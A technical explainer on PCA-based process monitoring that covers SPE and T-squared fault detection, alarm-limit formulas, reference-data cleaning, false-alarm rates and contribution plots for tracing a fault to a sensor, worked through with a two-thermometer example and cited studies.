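Here x* is what the sensors would have read without the fault, d is a vector of length 1 in the fault's direction, and f is the fault's size. If only the first thermometer has an error, d is (1, 0) and f is the error in standard deviations. If the water gets hotter, both readings rise together and d is (0.707, 0.707).

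### When detection is certain

The residual of x is the residual of x* plus f times the residual part of d. Normal variation may happen to push the other way and hide some of the fault. But if the SPE of x* is within its limit, δ², the residual of x* is at most δ long and can cancel at most that much. A fault that adds more than 2δ therefore leaves a residual longer than δ, which raises an alarm. The condition for certain detection by the SPE is

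f × (length of the residual part of d) > 2δ

T-squared on the scores, with limit τ², has a similar condition. Divide each score of d by the standard deviation of its component, and use the length of the resulting column:

f × (length of the scaled scores of d) > 2τ

Dunia and Qin (1998) derived detectability conditions for the SPE, including for faults with several possible directions, in *Subspace Approach to Multidimensional Fault Identification and Reconstruction*. Yue and Qin (2001) did the same for an index that combines the SPE with T-squared in *Reconstruction-based fault identification using a combined index*. The argument works for any index built from squares and products of the readings, and Mnassri, El Adel and Ouladsine develop this generalisation in *Generalization and analysis of sufficient conditions for PCA-based fault detectability and isolability*.

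For an error in the first thermometer, the residual part of d is (0.5, −0.5), with length 0.71. The SPE's limit is 0.66, so δ is 0.81, and the SPE is certain to detect the error once f exceeds 2 × 0.81/0.71, or about 2.3. The score of d is also 0.71, but dividing it by the component's standard deviation of 1.38 gives 0.51. With τ at 2.58, T-squared is certain to detect the error once f exceeds about 10. The table also includes the thermometer's own chart and the chance of detecting a smaller error on the first sample.

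| Chart | Detects an error of 1.5 standard deviations | Detection certain from |
|---|---|---|
| SPE | 78% | 2.3 |
| The thermometer's own chart | 14% | 5.2 |
| T-squared on the scores | 4% | 10 |

"Certain" here assumes that the normal part of the observation stays within its own limit. Zhao, He and colleagues (2020) point out in *Detection and Detectability of Intermittent Faults* that no chart can detect a fault with 100% probability when normal readings follow a normal distribution. For the thermometers, the SPE detects an error of 2.3 in about 99.5% of samples.

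Many faults too small to guarantee detection still raise alarms. In *Maximizing Fault Detectability with Closed-Loop Control*, Sun and Qin simulated a process in which the SPE was certain to detect a fault only if its size reached 5.12, but a fault of 4.56 still raised an alarm on 94.3% of samples. When they switched to a controller that kept the output as steady as possible, the rate rose to 97.7%, because there was less normal variation to hide the fault. In another test, where the fault affected the variable that the controller adjusts, T-squared missed nearly half the faulty samples under the original controller and none with the controller off. However, Sun and Qin warn that tuning a controller for better detection can make it worse at controlling the process.

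### Why faults in one sensor favour the SPE

An error in one sensor doesn't change the other readings, so it breaks that sensor's usual relations with them. Here d is the unit vector along the faulty sensor's axis, and the squared length of its residual part is 1 minus the sum of that sensor's squared loadings on the retained components. When many sensors share a few components, each loading is small and nearly all of the fault appears in the residual.

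With 100 thermometers on the pipe and one retained component, each loading is 0.1, so the residual part of a single-sensor fault is 0.995 times as long as the fault itself. An error would have to reach almost 490 standard deviations before T-squared on the scores was certain to detect it. The SPE detects an error of three standard deviations about 99% of the time, compared with 66% for the faulty thermometer's own chart.

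The SPE's condition for certain detection is nevertheless a fault of 7.4 standard deviations in this case, compared with 5.2 for the separate chart. The condition allows for the worst case, in which all the normal residual variation points directly against the fault, but this is very unlikely when the variation is spread over 99 directions. When the residual has many dimensions, the condition is therefore a poor guide to how often the SPE will detect a fault.

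A change in the water temperature, by contrast, shifts the readings entirely within the principal subspace, so the SPE cannot detect it at any size. T-squared is certain to detect it once both readings have risen by about five standard deviations. Many process faults fall between these extremes because they change several variables, but not in the usual proportions.

A sensor that is only weakly correlated with the others is an exception. One component may consist almost entirely of that sensor, and if the model retains it, an error in the sensor appears mainly in T-squared.

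### How the number of components matters

Each added component moves one direction from the residual to the principal subspace. The SPE loses any part of the fault along that direction, but its limit also falls because the residual contains less normal variation. Adding components unrelated to the fault therefore makes the SPE more sensitive to it. Adding a component close to the fault's direction moves most of the fault from the SPE to T-squared, which can be very sensitive to the fault if that component has a small variance. With both thermometer components retained, for example, T-squared is certain to detect an error in one thermometer once it reaches 2.6 standard deviations, compared with 10 when the model retains only one.

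Tamura and Tsujita used this effect to choose the number of components (*A Study on the Selection of Model Dimensions*, DYCOPS 2004 proceedings). They calculated each statistic for samples containing a known fault, divided it by its limit, and chose the number of components that made the ratio largest. They tested the method on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use to compare monitoring methods.

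The model used 16 sensors. Standard rules for choosing the number of components, such as cross-validation or explaining 80% of the variance, gave between two and eight. For some of the faults, the most sensitive models had many more.

| Fault | Components for the SPE | Components for T-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error in the reactor inlet flow sensor | 4 | 8 |
| Drift in the separator pressure sensor | 12 | 14 |
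| Random noise in the stripper pressure sensor | 13 | 14 |
| Random variation in a feed temperature | 14 | 15 |

The three faulty sensors were not part of any control loop. If they had been, the controllers would have reacted to the false readings and spread the disturbance to other variables.

To cover all the faults together, the method selected 11 components for the SPE and 12 for T-squared. The SPE was then insensitive to the flow sensor's error, but T-squared detected it. Tamura and Tsujita recommend using such a pair of models, or monitoring with models of every size if there is enough computing power. They found the same pattern in earlier work by Himes and co-workers with 51 sensors, where the SPE detected one fault fastest with 28 to 30 components, while T-squared needed 34 or more.

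The larger models raised more false alarms. On 10,000 new samples from normal operation, several had false-alarm rates of about 40% instead of the intended 5%. Tamura and Tsujita had to make the limits two to three times higher to bring the rate below 5%. They judged that the gain in sensitivity outweighed this correction in their simulation, but said the point needed more study. The method also requires examples or a description of the faults in advance, whereas ordinary PCA monitoring needs only normal data. Engineers can easily describe a constant error in one sensor, but they may have no data on a rare process fault.

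### Combining the two charts

The combined index of Yue and Qin divides each statistic by its own limit and adds the results:

φ = SPE/δ² + T²/τ²

An engineer then monitors φ on one chart with its own limit. For the two thermometers, φ is the full T-squared divided by 6.6, and its 99% limit is 1.39. This relation holds because the model drops only one component. In larger models, φ is not proportional to the full T-squared, because it measures the residual as the SPE does.

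A single chart has one overall false-alarm rate. For the thermometers this is 1%, compared with 2% for two separate charts with 1% limits. A single chart can also detect a fault that raises both statistics moderately. At (2.9, 1.9), T-squared is 6.1 and the SPE is 0.5, both within their limits, but φ is 1.67 and raises an alarm. But the combined chart can miss a fault that affects only one of the statistics. At (0.6, −0.6), the SPE is 0.72, just over its limit, while φ is only 1.09 and raises no alarm.

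The combined index φ also does not distinguish between kinds of departure. It is about 2.5 both for R, an extreme case of the normal pattern, and for (0.92, −0.92), which breaks the pattern although each reading is close to its mean. An engineer who uses φ to trigger alarms still needs the separate statistics to investigate each alarm.

Some new systems still use two charts. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a framework for AI agents that respond to faults in chemical plants. The framework confirms a fault when either statistic exceeds its limit on three consecutive samples.

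### Should the residual be weighted?

The SPE does not divide by the variances, so it can miss real faults in directions that normally vary very little. Suppose a model drops two components, with variances of 0.1 and 0.001. The SPE is certain to detect a departure of about 1.6 along either of them, but that is more than 50 times the normal standard deviation of the component with the smaller variance.

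The alternative is to divide each squared residual score by its variance, which gives T-squared on the dropped components. This weighted version is certain to detect a departure of 0.19 along the low-variance component. It is slightly less sensitive along the other, where the threshold rises from 1.6 to 1.9.

In *Standardized Q-statistic for improved sensitivity in the monitoring of residuals in MSPC*, Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000) propose one of several compromises. They divide each variable's residual by its standard deviation in normal operation before squaring and summing. This allows for variables that the model describes less well than others and avoids inverting the full covariance matrix. They tested the method on simulated batches of a styrene–butadiene polymer, using 48 normal batches as reference data. In one test batch, an impurity entered the reactor from the start. The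 ordinary SPE was well below its 95% limit, but the standardised version was above its own. Both versions detected a second batch with heavier contamination, and neither raised an alarm on a normal test batch.

In data from a DuPont polymer plant, one batch was above the 99% limit on the unstandardised statistic but below it on the standardised one. That batch had large residuals at the start of the run, when normal batches also vary a lot. Weighting can therefore remove doubtful alarms as well as reveal faults.

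Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Fault detection and diagnosis strategy based on a weighted and combined index*, also report that the SPE detects faults less well when the residual variables have very different distributions. Their index combines a weighted distance with the ordinary squared distance. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *On the Application of PCA Technique to Fault Diagnosis*, propose a statistic similar to Hawkins's earlier weighted statistic but without its numerical drawback.

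The strongest recent case for weighting comes from medical images. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) tested detectors of images unlike those in a reference set. A pretrained neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. A second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct the reference images' features, much as PCA does but without being limited to flat surfaces. The MaRS score is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the residual, using the covariance of the reference residuals.

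The tests covered microscope images of cells, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Di Salvo and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. MaRS averaged 86.0%, compared with 81.6% for an autoencoder whose residual was scored by its plain length. On skin lesions, the hardest test, MaRS scored 59.2% and the autoencoder 50.9%.

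These results support weighting, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline. An unweighted PCA residual, the closest equivalent of the SPE, averaged 85.0%, only one percentage point below MaRS. A Mahalanobis distance on the features themselves, which also used class labels, averaged 85.3%.

Di Salvo and colleagues examined the residuals for one pair of image collections to find out why weighting helped. Fewer than a third of the directions contained over 90% of the normal residual variance. Relative to normal variation, the unfamiliar images deviated 1.64 times as much in the remaining low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. MaRS also performed worse when the features were normalised first, which evened out the variances.

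Low-variance directions may contain a useful signal in image features but mostly noise in plant data. A fixed network always gives the same features for the same image, so a property that hardly varies across the reference images may be a stable fact about them. In a plant, a very small variance may only reflect rounding or a few unusually steady weeks. Weighting makes sense when the reference data are sufficient to estimate the small variances well and small departures in those directions matter. The plain SPE is safer when data are scarce or the smallest variances come from rounding. Standardising each variable's residual is a reasonable compromise. An engineer can check any of these choices by counting false alarms on normal data not used to fit the model.

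### What neither statistic can detect

Every fault direction affects at least one of the two statistics, because a direction of length 1 cannot have both a zero residual part and zero scores. Any fault that changes the measured readings will therefore raise an alarm on at least one chart if it becomes large enough. A harmful fault can still escape both charts if it stays small or leaves the readings unchanged.

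Suppose the water is 2 °C too hot, which is one standard deviation on each thermometer. This does not affect the SPE, and T-squared raises an alarm on only about 6% of samples, compared with its 1% false-alarm rate. The same happens if a technician calibrates both thermometers against a faulty standard and they read 2 °C too high. The readings still agree and are within their usual range, so no statistic calculated from these two readings can distinguish the error from a normal rise in water temperature.

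If such a fault lasts, averaging can reveal it. Zhao and colleagues calculate the full T-squared from the mean of the latest samples instead of a single sample. With plenty of reference data and independent samples, averaging 25 samples means a fault needs to be only a fifth as large to be certain of detection. For T-squared on the scores, that would lower the threshold for the water temperature to about one standard deviation. But a long average dilutes a short fault with normal readings, so Zhao and colleagues run several charts with different averaging periods at once.

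A controller can also hide a fault. If a heat exchanger becomes fouled, the controller may keep the temperature at its target by opening a valve further, so only the valve position shows the change. *OperAItor* addresses this by including the controllers' outputs, as well as 34 process measurements, among the 42 inputs to its PCA model. A model without those outputs has no direct record of the controller's compensation.

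Faults left in the reference data can also hide later ones, as on a single-variable chart. Suppose that in 15% of the reference samples the thermometers disagreed as much as at Q, sometimes with one warmer and sometimes with the other. The variance of their disagreement would rise from 0.1 to about 0.76 and the SPE's limit from 0.66 to about 5.0, so Q, with an SPE of 4.5, would raise no alarm. Westerhuis and colleagues guarded against this by removing two of 50 simulated batches and three of 50 industrial ones that were outside the control limits. Such cleaning works for occasional faults that stand out. It doesn't help if a plant has always run too hot for its pipes, because the dangerous temperature is then the centre of the reference data and gives the lowest possible T-squared.

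### Harmless changes that raise alarms

A harmless change can raise an alarm on either chart. Sun and Qin give a normal change of operating point as an example of what T-squared detects. The SPE responds to harmless changes in the relations between variables. For example, if a technician moves one of the two thermometers further along the pipe, where the water is normally 5 °C cooler, the SPE will raise an alarm on nearly every sample although both thermometers are accurate. Neither the size of the statistic nor which chart raised the alarm can show that the change is harmless, so the operator needs other information, such as the maintenance log or the production schedule. A permanent change also requires new reference data.

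## How are alarm limits set?

Engineers set an alarm limit by choosing an acceptable false alarm rate and calculating the value that gives it. *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* (Capezza, Centofanti and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into two phases. In Phase I, engineers find reference data that represent normal operation, fit the model and calculate the limits. In Phase II, they compare new observations with those limits.

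### Cleaning the reference data

Phase I can remove a large share of the data. In *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes*, Nomikos and MacGregor (1995) studied a DuPont reactor that makes a polymer in batches of about two hours. Its sensors record ten variables at 100 points in each batch. A PCA model of 55 past batches separated six from the rest by their scores and a seventh by its residual. A second model, fitted without those seven, separated another eight. Nomikos and MacGregor also excluded four batches whose product was poor or borderline, although their readings looked ordinary. That left 36 batches as reference data.

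Cleaning can also remove normal samples. About ten in every 1,000 normal samples lie beyond a 99% limit by chance. If an engineer deletes them and refits the model, the limits tighten and a few more normal samples fall outside. Engineers therefore look for a cause before they remove a sample.

### Why T-squared needs a different limit in each phase

The formula for T-squared is the same in both phases, but its values follow different distributions because the engineer judges each reference observation against a mean and covariance that it helped to determine. An extreme observation pulls the mean towards itself and increases the variance in its own direction, which lowers its T-squared. With n reference observations, none can have a T-squared above (n − 1)²/n, which is 18.05 for 20 observations.

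A new observation does not affect the estimated mean and covariance, so its T-squared has no upper bound. Errors in those estimates also tend to make its T-squared larger than it would be with the true values.

In Phase I, T-squared follows a rescaled beta distribution, which is confined to a fixed range. According to SAS's *The SHEWHART Procedure*, Gnanadesikan and Kettenring proved this in 1972. Tracy, Young and Mason used the result in 1992 to set initial limits for a chemical process that was just starting up, with measurements of impurities, temperature and concentration. MacGregor and Kourti cite the same 1992 paper for the Phase II limit, which uses the F distribution. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the two limits are:

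Phase I: τ² = [(n − 1)²/n] × B

Phase II: τ² = [(n − 1)(n + 1)k / (n(n − k))] × F

- n is the number of reference observations.
- k is the number of retained components.
- B is the value that a beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (n − k − 1)/2 exceeds 1% of the time.
- F is the value that an F distribution with k and n − k degrees of freedom exceeds 1% of the time.

The formulas are exact for the full T-squared, where k is the number of variables, if the data are normal and independent. They are approximate for T-squared on the scores, because the engineer has also estimated the component directions.

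With two components and 20 reference observations, F is 6.01. Multiplying it by 19 × 21 × 2 / (20 × 18), or 2.22, gives a Phase II limit of 13.3. The limits converge as the reference set grows.

| Reference observations | Phase I limit | Phase II limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.6 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Mean and covariance known | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Using the wrong limit matters most when the reference set is small. With 20 reference observations, applying the known-covariance limit of 9.2 to new data would raise the average false-alarm rate from 1% to 3.3%, and applying the Phase I limit would raise it to 5.6%. Judging the reference data by the Phase II limit of 13.3 would make cleaning almost useless, because a normal reference observation would exceed that limit only about once in 90,000 times and many faulty ones would also stay below it.

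More components require more data. With ten components and 50 reference observations, the Phase II limit is 35, compared with 23 when the mean and covariance are known.

Some engineers use simpler rules. In *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, Duma, Jorry and colleagues (2025) set a warning limit at two standard deviations above the average T-squared and an alarm limit at three, aiming for false-alarm rates of 5% and 1%. T-squared does not follow a bell curve, but for a four-component model like theirs with plenty of normal data, the rule gives rates of about 4.7% and 1.4%.

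### Two limits for the SPE

When the dropped components have different variances, the SPE has no simple exact distribution, so engineers use one of two approximations. Both start from three totals over the dropped components, where λ is the variance of each:

θ₁ = Σλ, θ₂ = Σλ², θ₃ = Σλ³

Jackson and Mudholkar's limit comes from raising the SPE to a power that makes its distribution nearly normal. Yu and Sun (2012), in *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring*, write it as

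δ² = θ₁ [1 + θ₂h₀(h₀ − 1)/θ₁² + z√(2θ₂h₀²)/θ₁]^(1/h₀)

- δ² is the limit for the SPE.
- h₀ is the power, equal to 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²).
- z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds at the chosen false-alarm rate, which is 2.33 for 1%. If h₀ is negative, z is negative too.

The other approximation, which George Box published in 1954, treats the SPE as a chi-squared variable multiplied by a constant. A chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom has a mean of h and a variance of 2h. Multiplying it by g gives a mean of gh and a variance of 2g²h. The SPE has a mean of θ₁ and a variance of 2θ₂, so the two match when

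g = θ₂/θ₁ and h = θ₁²/θ₂

The limit is g times the value that a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom exceeds 1% of the time.

Suppose a model drops four components with variances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Then θ₁ is 0.6, θ₂ is 0.1 and θ₃ is 0.018.

1. For Jackson and Mudholkar's limit, h₀ is 1 − 0.0216/0.03 = 0.28. The bracket is 1 − 0.056 + 0.486 = 1.43, and raising it to the power 1/0.28 gives 3.58. The limit is 0.6 × 3.58 = 2.15.
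2. For Box's limit, g is 0.167 and h is 3.6. The chi-squared value is 12.5, so the limit is 0.167 × 12.5 = 2.09.

Direct calculation is also possible for these variances and gives 2.12. The two approximations have true false-alarm rates of 0.9% and 1.1%, so the choice between them hardly matters here.

The choice of formula matters more if the model drops one component with a much larger variance than the other dropped components. Suppose one dropped component has a variance of 1 and 50 others each have a variance of 0.02. The correct limit is about 7.6, but Jackson and Mudholkar's formula gives 10.7 and Box's gives 6.7. Jackson and Mudholkar's limit would raise false alarms on 0.2% of samples and miss more faults, while Box's would raise false alarms on 1.7%. Nomikos and MacGregor expect the two formulas to agree once the model has retained most of the important components. Yu and Sun consider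 the conditions for agreement uncommon and recommend Box's limit.

Box's method also works directly from recorded SPE values. If their mean is m and their variance is v, then g is v/(2m) and h is 2m²/v. Nomikos and MacGregor used it this way because they needed a separate limit for each of the 100 points in a batch. With only 36 batches, the limits would have fluctuated from one point to the next, so they pooled the values at each point with those at the two points on either side, giving 180 values for each limit. They warn that outliers or a small number of values can distort the result.

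The meaning of a 1% limit can also vary between software packages. SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure* uses a two-sided version of Jackson and Mudholkar's formula, which divides the permitted false alarms between an upper and a lower limit. With the four variances above, this raises the upper limit from 2.15 to 2.44.

Neither formula accounts for using the same data to fit the model and set the limits. PCA chooses its components to make the reference residuals small, so new normal observations usually have larger residuals. When the reference set is small compared with the number of variables, limits calculated from its residuals are too low. Capezza and colleagues avoid this by randomly splitting the reference data, fitting the model to one part and calculating both limits from the other.

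### When the data are not normal

All these formulas assume normally distributed data. Scores are often close to normal, because each is a weighted sum of many readings and such sums tend towards the normal distribution. Nomikos and MacGregor found that their scores were close to normal except at the first few points of each batch.

Even a modest departure from normality has a large effect on the false alarm rate when limits are strict. Suppose a score follows Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails. A limit meant to give 1% false alarms then gives 2.1%, and one meant to give 0.1% gives 0.8%, eight times the intended rate.

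An engineer can avoid assuming a distribution for the statistic by using an empirical quantile as the limit. The engineer calculates the statistic for a large set of observations from normal operation and sets the limit so that 1% of the values lie above it. With 1,000 observations, ten values lie above the limit. The limit depends on which observations were sampled, so the true false-alarm rate usually falls between 0.4% and 1.6%. With only 100 observations and the limit set at the highest value, there is about a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 3%. A limit for a 0.1% rate needs several thousand observations to be reliable.

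Kernel density estimation smooths the empirical distribution. It replaces each recorded value with a small bell curve and averages the curves. The limit c is the point with 1% of the total area to its right:

(1/n) Σ [1 − Φ((c − sᵢ)/b)] = 0.01

Here the sᵢ are the n recorded values of the statistic, b is the width of each bell curve, called the bandwidth, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Smoothing lets the limit fall between recorded values and makes it less dependent on any one of them. But a wide bandwidth raises the limit, and the recorded values provide little information about values beyond the highest one, so the method still needs a large reference set.

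### What a false-alarm rate costs

Even a 1% false alarm rate can produce many alarms if the detector makes decisions often. A detector that checks the plant every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. Blakely (2026) calculates in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* that a 1% rate then produces about 29 false alarms a day, and a 0.1% rate about three. If an operator takes ten minutes to investigate each one, they would spend nearly five hours a day on false alarms at the 1% rate and half an hour at the 0.1% rate.

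Engineers also describe a chart by its average run length, the average number of samples until its first alarm. If samples are independent, this is 1 divided by the probability of an alarm on each sample. A 1% false-alarm rate gives an average run length of 100 samples in normal operation, or 50 minutes at one sample every 30 seconds. Individual runs vary widely, and half end within 69 samples.

During a fault, a short average run length is better. The table shows how a stricter limit affects two tests on the pair of thermometers. One uses the SPE to detect an error of 1.5 standard deviations in one thermometer, and the other uses T-squared on the scores to detect water that is 2 °C too hot.

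| Average number of samples until an alarm | 1% limit | 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, either chart | 100 | 1,000 |
| Error in one thermometer, SPE | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Water 2 °C too hot, T-squared | 16 | 85 |

The stricter limit is well worth using for the thermometer error, since it removes 90% of the false alarms and delays detection by less than one sample on average. For the hot water, it increases the delay from about 8 minutes to more than 40. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage the heat can do before the alarm.

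Average run length is especially useful for charts that accumulate evidence over time, such as the CUSUM, because their probability of an alarm changes from sample to sample, depending on the total accumulated so far. MacGregor and Kourti explain that designers choose the CUSUM's limit to give a specified average run length in normal operation, then compare designs by how quickly each detects a shift of a given size.

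With normal data, T-squared on the scores and the SPE are independent, so running both charts with 1% limits gives an overall false-alarm rate of 1.99%. About 57 samples a day then trigger a false alarm, and the average run length falls to 50 samples. To bring the overall rate back to 1%, the engineer can set each chart's rate to 0.5%. For the thermometers, this raises the T-squared limit from 6.6 to 7.9 and the SPE limit from 0.66 to 0.79.

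Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If a chart makes 100 independent tests during a batch, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. An isolated crossing is therefore weak evidence of a fault. In one batch that turned out well, Kourti and MacGregor found that 15 of 375 SPE values were above the 95% limit and one was above the 99% limit. Chance alone would put about 19 values above the 95% limit and about four above the 99% limit.

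A rule that requires several consecutive crossings, such as the three in *OperAItor*, reduces false alarms but delays the alarm by at least two samples. If samples were independent and taken every 30 seconds, three consecutive crossings of a 1% limit would happen by chance about once a year. They would be more frequent in a real plant, where readings taken that close together tend to be similar.

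### How broad should the reference data be?

The reference data should include every condition the engineer wants the charts to accept, because harmless conditions missing from it raise alarms. Including other conditions can make faults look normal.

The thermometer example shows how large these effects can be. The engineer might collect reference data in an unusually steady week, when the water temperature varies half as much as usual, or during a period of frequent load changes, when it varies twice as much as usual. The table gives the results in each case for T-squared with a nominal 1% limit, after the plant returns to its usual variation.

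| Reference data | False alarms a day | Chance of detecting water 6 °C too hot on one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Steady week | 480 | 95% |
| Usual operation | 29 | 69% |
| Frequent load changes | Almost none | 2% |

The SPE performs the same in all three cases because the relation between the thermometers has not changed. A large number of samples would not solve the problem either. Readings taken every 30 seconds for a day give 2,880 samples, but they reflect only that day's weather, raw materials and production rate.

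Some normal conditions may need separate treatment, as in Nomikos and MacGregor's reactor. Every few hundred batches, the plant stops the reactor for maintenance and cleaning, which changes how it transfers heat during the next few batches. The reference data came from a reactor that had been running for some time, so the model was unsuitable for the first batches after a stop. Adding those batches to the reference set would make the charts accept the same heat-transfer behaviour at any time, including when it was a fault.

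Leaving rare conditions out of the reference data causes the opposite problem, false alarms. Blakely kept every operating regime in the data because a detector trained only on the most common one would flag the others as faults. Including them all made the description of normal operation less precise. For batch processes, MacGregor and Kourti advise using more than 50 good batches to estimate the limits correctly.

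### Faults in the reference data

Faults left in the reference data raise the SPE's limit, as in the earlier example of disagreeing thermometers. They do not change the T-squared limit from the F distribution, which depends only on the number of observations and components. However, they increase the variances that the T-squared formula divides by, so later faults give a lower T-squared.

Suppose that in 10% of the reference samples the water was as hot as at R, where both thermometers read four standard deviations above their means. The mean moves towards these samples, and the variance of the agreement component rises from 1.9 to 4.8. T-squared at R falls from 16.8 to 5.4, below its limit of 6.6. Both thermometers must now read almost 9 °C above normal before the chart raises an alarm, compared with 5 °C when the data are clean.

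How much the SPE's limit rises depends on the method. Suppose that in 2% of the reference samples the thermometers disagreed as much as at Q, in either direction. Both formulas based on the component variances raise the limit from 0.66 to about 1.3, so Q, with an SPE of 4.5, still triggers an alarm. But an empirical 99% quantile falls in the middle of the faulty samples, at about 4.5, so the chart would miss about half of later faults like Q. Empirical limits are therefore risky when the share of faulty reference samples may exceed the intended false-alarm rate.

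Capezza and colleagues compare two ways to handle outliers. The first is to remove them, refit the model and repeat. This works well for a few extreme outliers but can miss moderate ones. The second is to keep all the data and use robust estimates, which limit the influence of outliers. One such method, the minimum covariance determinant, calculates the mean and covariance from the most tightly clustered subset of observations.

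Many robust methods assume that most samples are entirely free of faults, which may not be true in a plant with many sensors. If 1% of readings are wrong and the errors occur independently, about 41% of samples from 52 sensors contain at least one. Capezza and colleagues therefore look for faulty readings first and replace them with estimates based on the other measurements, so that one bad reading does not spoil a whole sample. They then fit a robust version of PCA to guard against samples that are unusual as a whole. They developed the method for spot welding of car bodies, where one weld on an item can have an abnormal electrical resistance curve while the other welds are sound.

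## How is the cause of an alarm traced?

When a chart raises an alarm, the operator still has to find out what went wrong in a plant that may have hundreds of sensors. The usual first step is a contribution plot, a bar chart that divides the statistic that raised the alarm into a contribution from each variable. Engineers investigate the variables with the tallest bars first. The plot requires the model behind the charts but no records of earlier faults.

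### Dividing the statistics among the variables

The SPE is already a sum with one term for each variable, so the contribution of variable i is its squared residual:

cᵢ = eᵢ²

T-squared on the scores is harder to divide, because each score combines all the variables. One common formula is

cᵢ = xᵢ (pᵢ₁t₁/λ₁ + … + pᵢₖtₖ/λₖ)

Here xᵢ is the standardised reading and pᵢ₁ is its loading on the first component, which has score t₁ and variance λ₁. The contributions add up to T-squared. At (6, 0), where only the first thermometer is away from its mean, they are 9.5 and 0. They can be negative. At (7, −1) they are 11.1 and −1.6, because the second reading moves the score back towards the centre. Another formula keeps every contribution positive, but at (6, 0) it gives each thermometer 4.7. Software packages that use different formulas can therefore draw different plots for the same alarm.

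Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), in *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, advise examining the contributions to the SPE if the SPE is over its limit, and the contributions to T-squared if only T-squared is. Some variables have large residuals even in normal operation, so a large contribution may mean little. They therefore give each contribution its own limit, based on the same variable's residuals in the reference data. Finally, they recommend plotting the suspect variable's readings over time against their normal course. This shows whether the variable was too high or too low, which a squared residual does not, and whether it drifted or jumped.

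### Fouling in a polyethylene reactor

MacGregor and Kourti demonstrate the method on a simulated tubular reactor that makes low-density polyethylene. Temperatures, pressures and flows are available frequently, but product measurements are available only once an hour. Their partial least squares model has three components, which explain 90% of the variation in the product data.

Fouling gradually built up in the second zone of the reactor from observation 51. Both charts raised an alarm before laboratory results were available. The SPE contribution plot for observation 51 highlighted the temperatures of the reaction mixture leaving zone two and the coolant entering the zone's jacket. Together they suggest a heat transfer problem, which could lead an operator to suspect fouling.

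The last step depends on the operator's knowledge of reactors, since the plot only identifies two temperatures. MacGregor and Kourti say these plots greatly narrow the search but do not establish the cause. For plants with very many variables, they suggest dividing the sensors into blocks, such as one for each reactor zone. The engineer first finds the block where the abnormal event occurred and then looks at the contributions within it.

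### Why a healthy sensor can have a tall bar

Suppose the water is warm and both thermometers should read 1.5, but the second has failed and reads −1.5. This observation, Q, has the residual (1.5, −1.5), so each thermometer contributes 2.25 to the SPE of 4.5. The plot would look the same if the first thermometer had failed instead. In this model the two residuals are always equal and opposite, so the SPE plot can never show which thermometer is wrong.

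The cause is the way the model reconstructs each reading from all the others. The residual of variable i is

eᵢ = (1 − cᵢᵢ)xᵢ − Σ cᵢⱼxⱼ

where the sum covers all the other variables, and cᵢⱼ is the product of the loadings of variables i and j, added up over the retained components. An error of size f in sensor j therefore changes the residual of a healthy sensor i by −cᵢⱼf. Engineers call this smearing. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, point out that it tends to be worst between variables that are correlated in the reference data, because their loadings are similar.

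More sensors can reduce the problem. For the two thermometers, cᵢⱼ is 0.5. With 100 thermometers on the pipe and one retained component, it is 0.01, and a single faulty thermometer's own contribution is about 99% of the SPE its fault causes.

In other cases, a working sensor has the tallest bar. In the earlier example of a plant that records two flows and their total, suppose that the flows are independent and the three standard deviations are 3, 4 and 5 litres per minute. The dropped component represents the balance between the three meters. An error in any meter is then divided in the same way, with 18% of the SPE assigned to the first flow, 32% to the second and 50% to the total. If the first flow's meter fails, its bar is still the shortest of the three, however large the error.

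Westerhuis and colleagues found smearing in a model of a heating system, built from data from 45 normal industrial batches. In a simulated new batch, the temperature of the heating jacket and the supply pressure jumped halfway through, while the temperature of the heating coil followed its average course exactly. The coil's residual still became large. When they analysed the whole batch at once, false residuals also appeared before the jump. These disappeared when they calculated the residuals as if the data were arriving live, but the coil's false residual remained.

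### Correcting one reading at a time

Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, measure how much the statistic falls when one variable is corrected:

1. Choose a variable and find the value for it that makes the statistic as small as possible, leaving the other readings unchanged.
2. Record how far the statistic falls. This is the variable's reconstruction-based contribution.
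3. Repeat for every variable and rank the results.

For the SPE, the result is the ordinary contribution divided by a constant for each variable:

RBCᵢ = eᵢ² / (1 − cᵢᵢ)

The division compensates for the small residual that an error in some sensors leaves. Alcala and Qin proved that if one sensor has an error so large that normal variation is negligible, its reconstruction-based contribution is at least as large as any healthy sensor's. Ordinary contributions have no such guarantee, as the flow meters show.

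But the theorem allows ties, and Q is an example. Changing the second reading from −1.5 to 1.5 reduces the SPE from 4.5 to 0, and so does changing the first from 1.5 to −1.5, so both thermometers get 4.5. The three flow meters also tie, because correcting any one of them restores the balance. For T-squared, Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho (2017) proved in *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* that all variables tie whenever the model keeps only one component.

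Alcala and Qin also simulated 2,000 errors of varying size, each in one of six sensors. Among the errors that the SPE detected, ordinary contributions to the SPE identified the right sensor 78.3% of the time and reconstruction-based contributions 90.9%. Using the combined index of the SPE and T-squared raised these rates to 95.3% and 97.9%, so the choice of statistic mattered more here than the choice of contribution formula.

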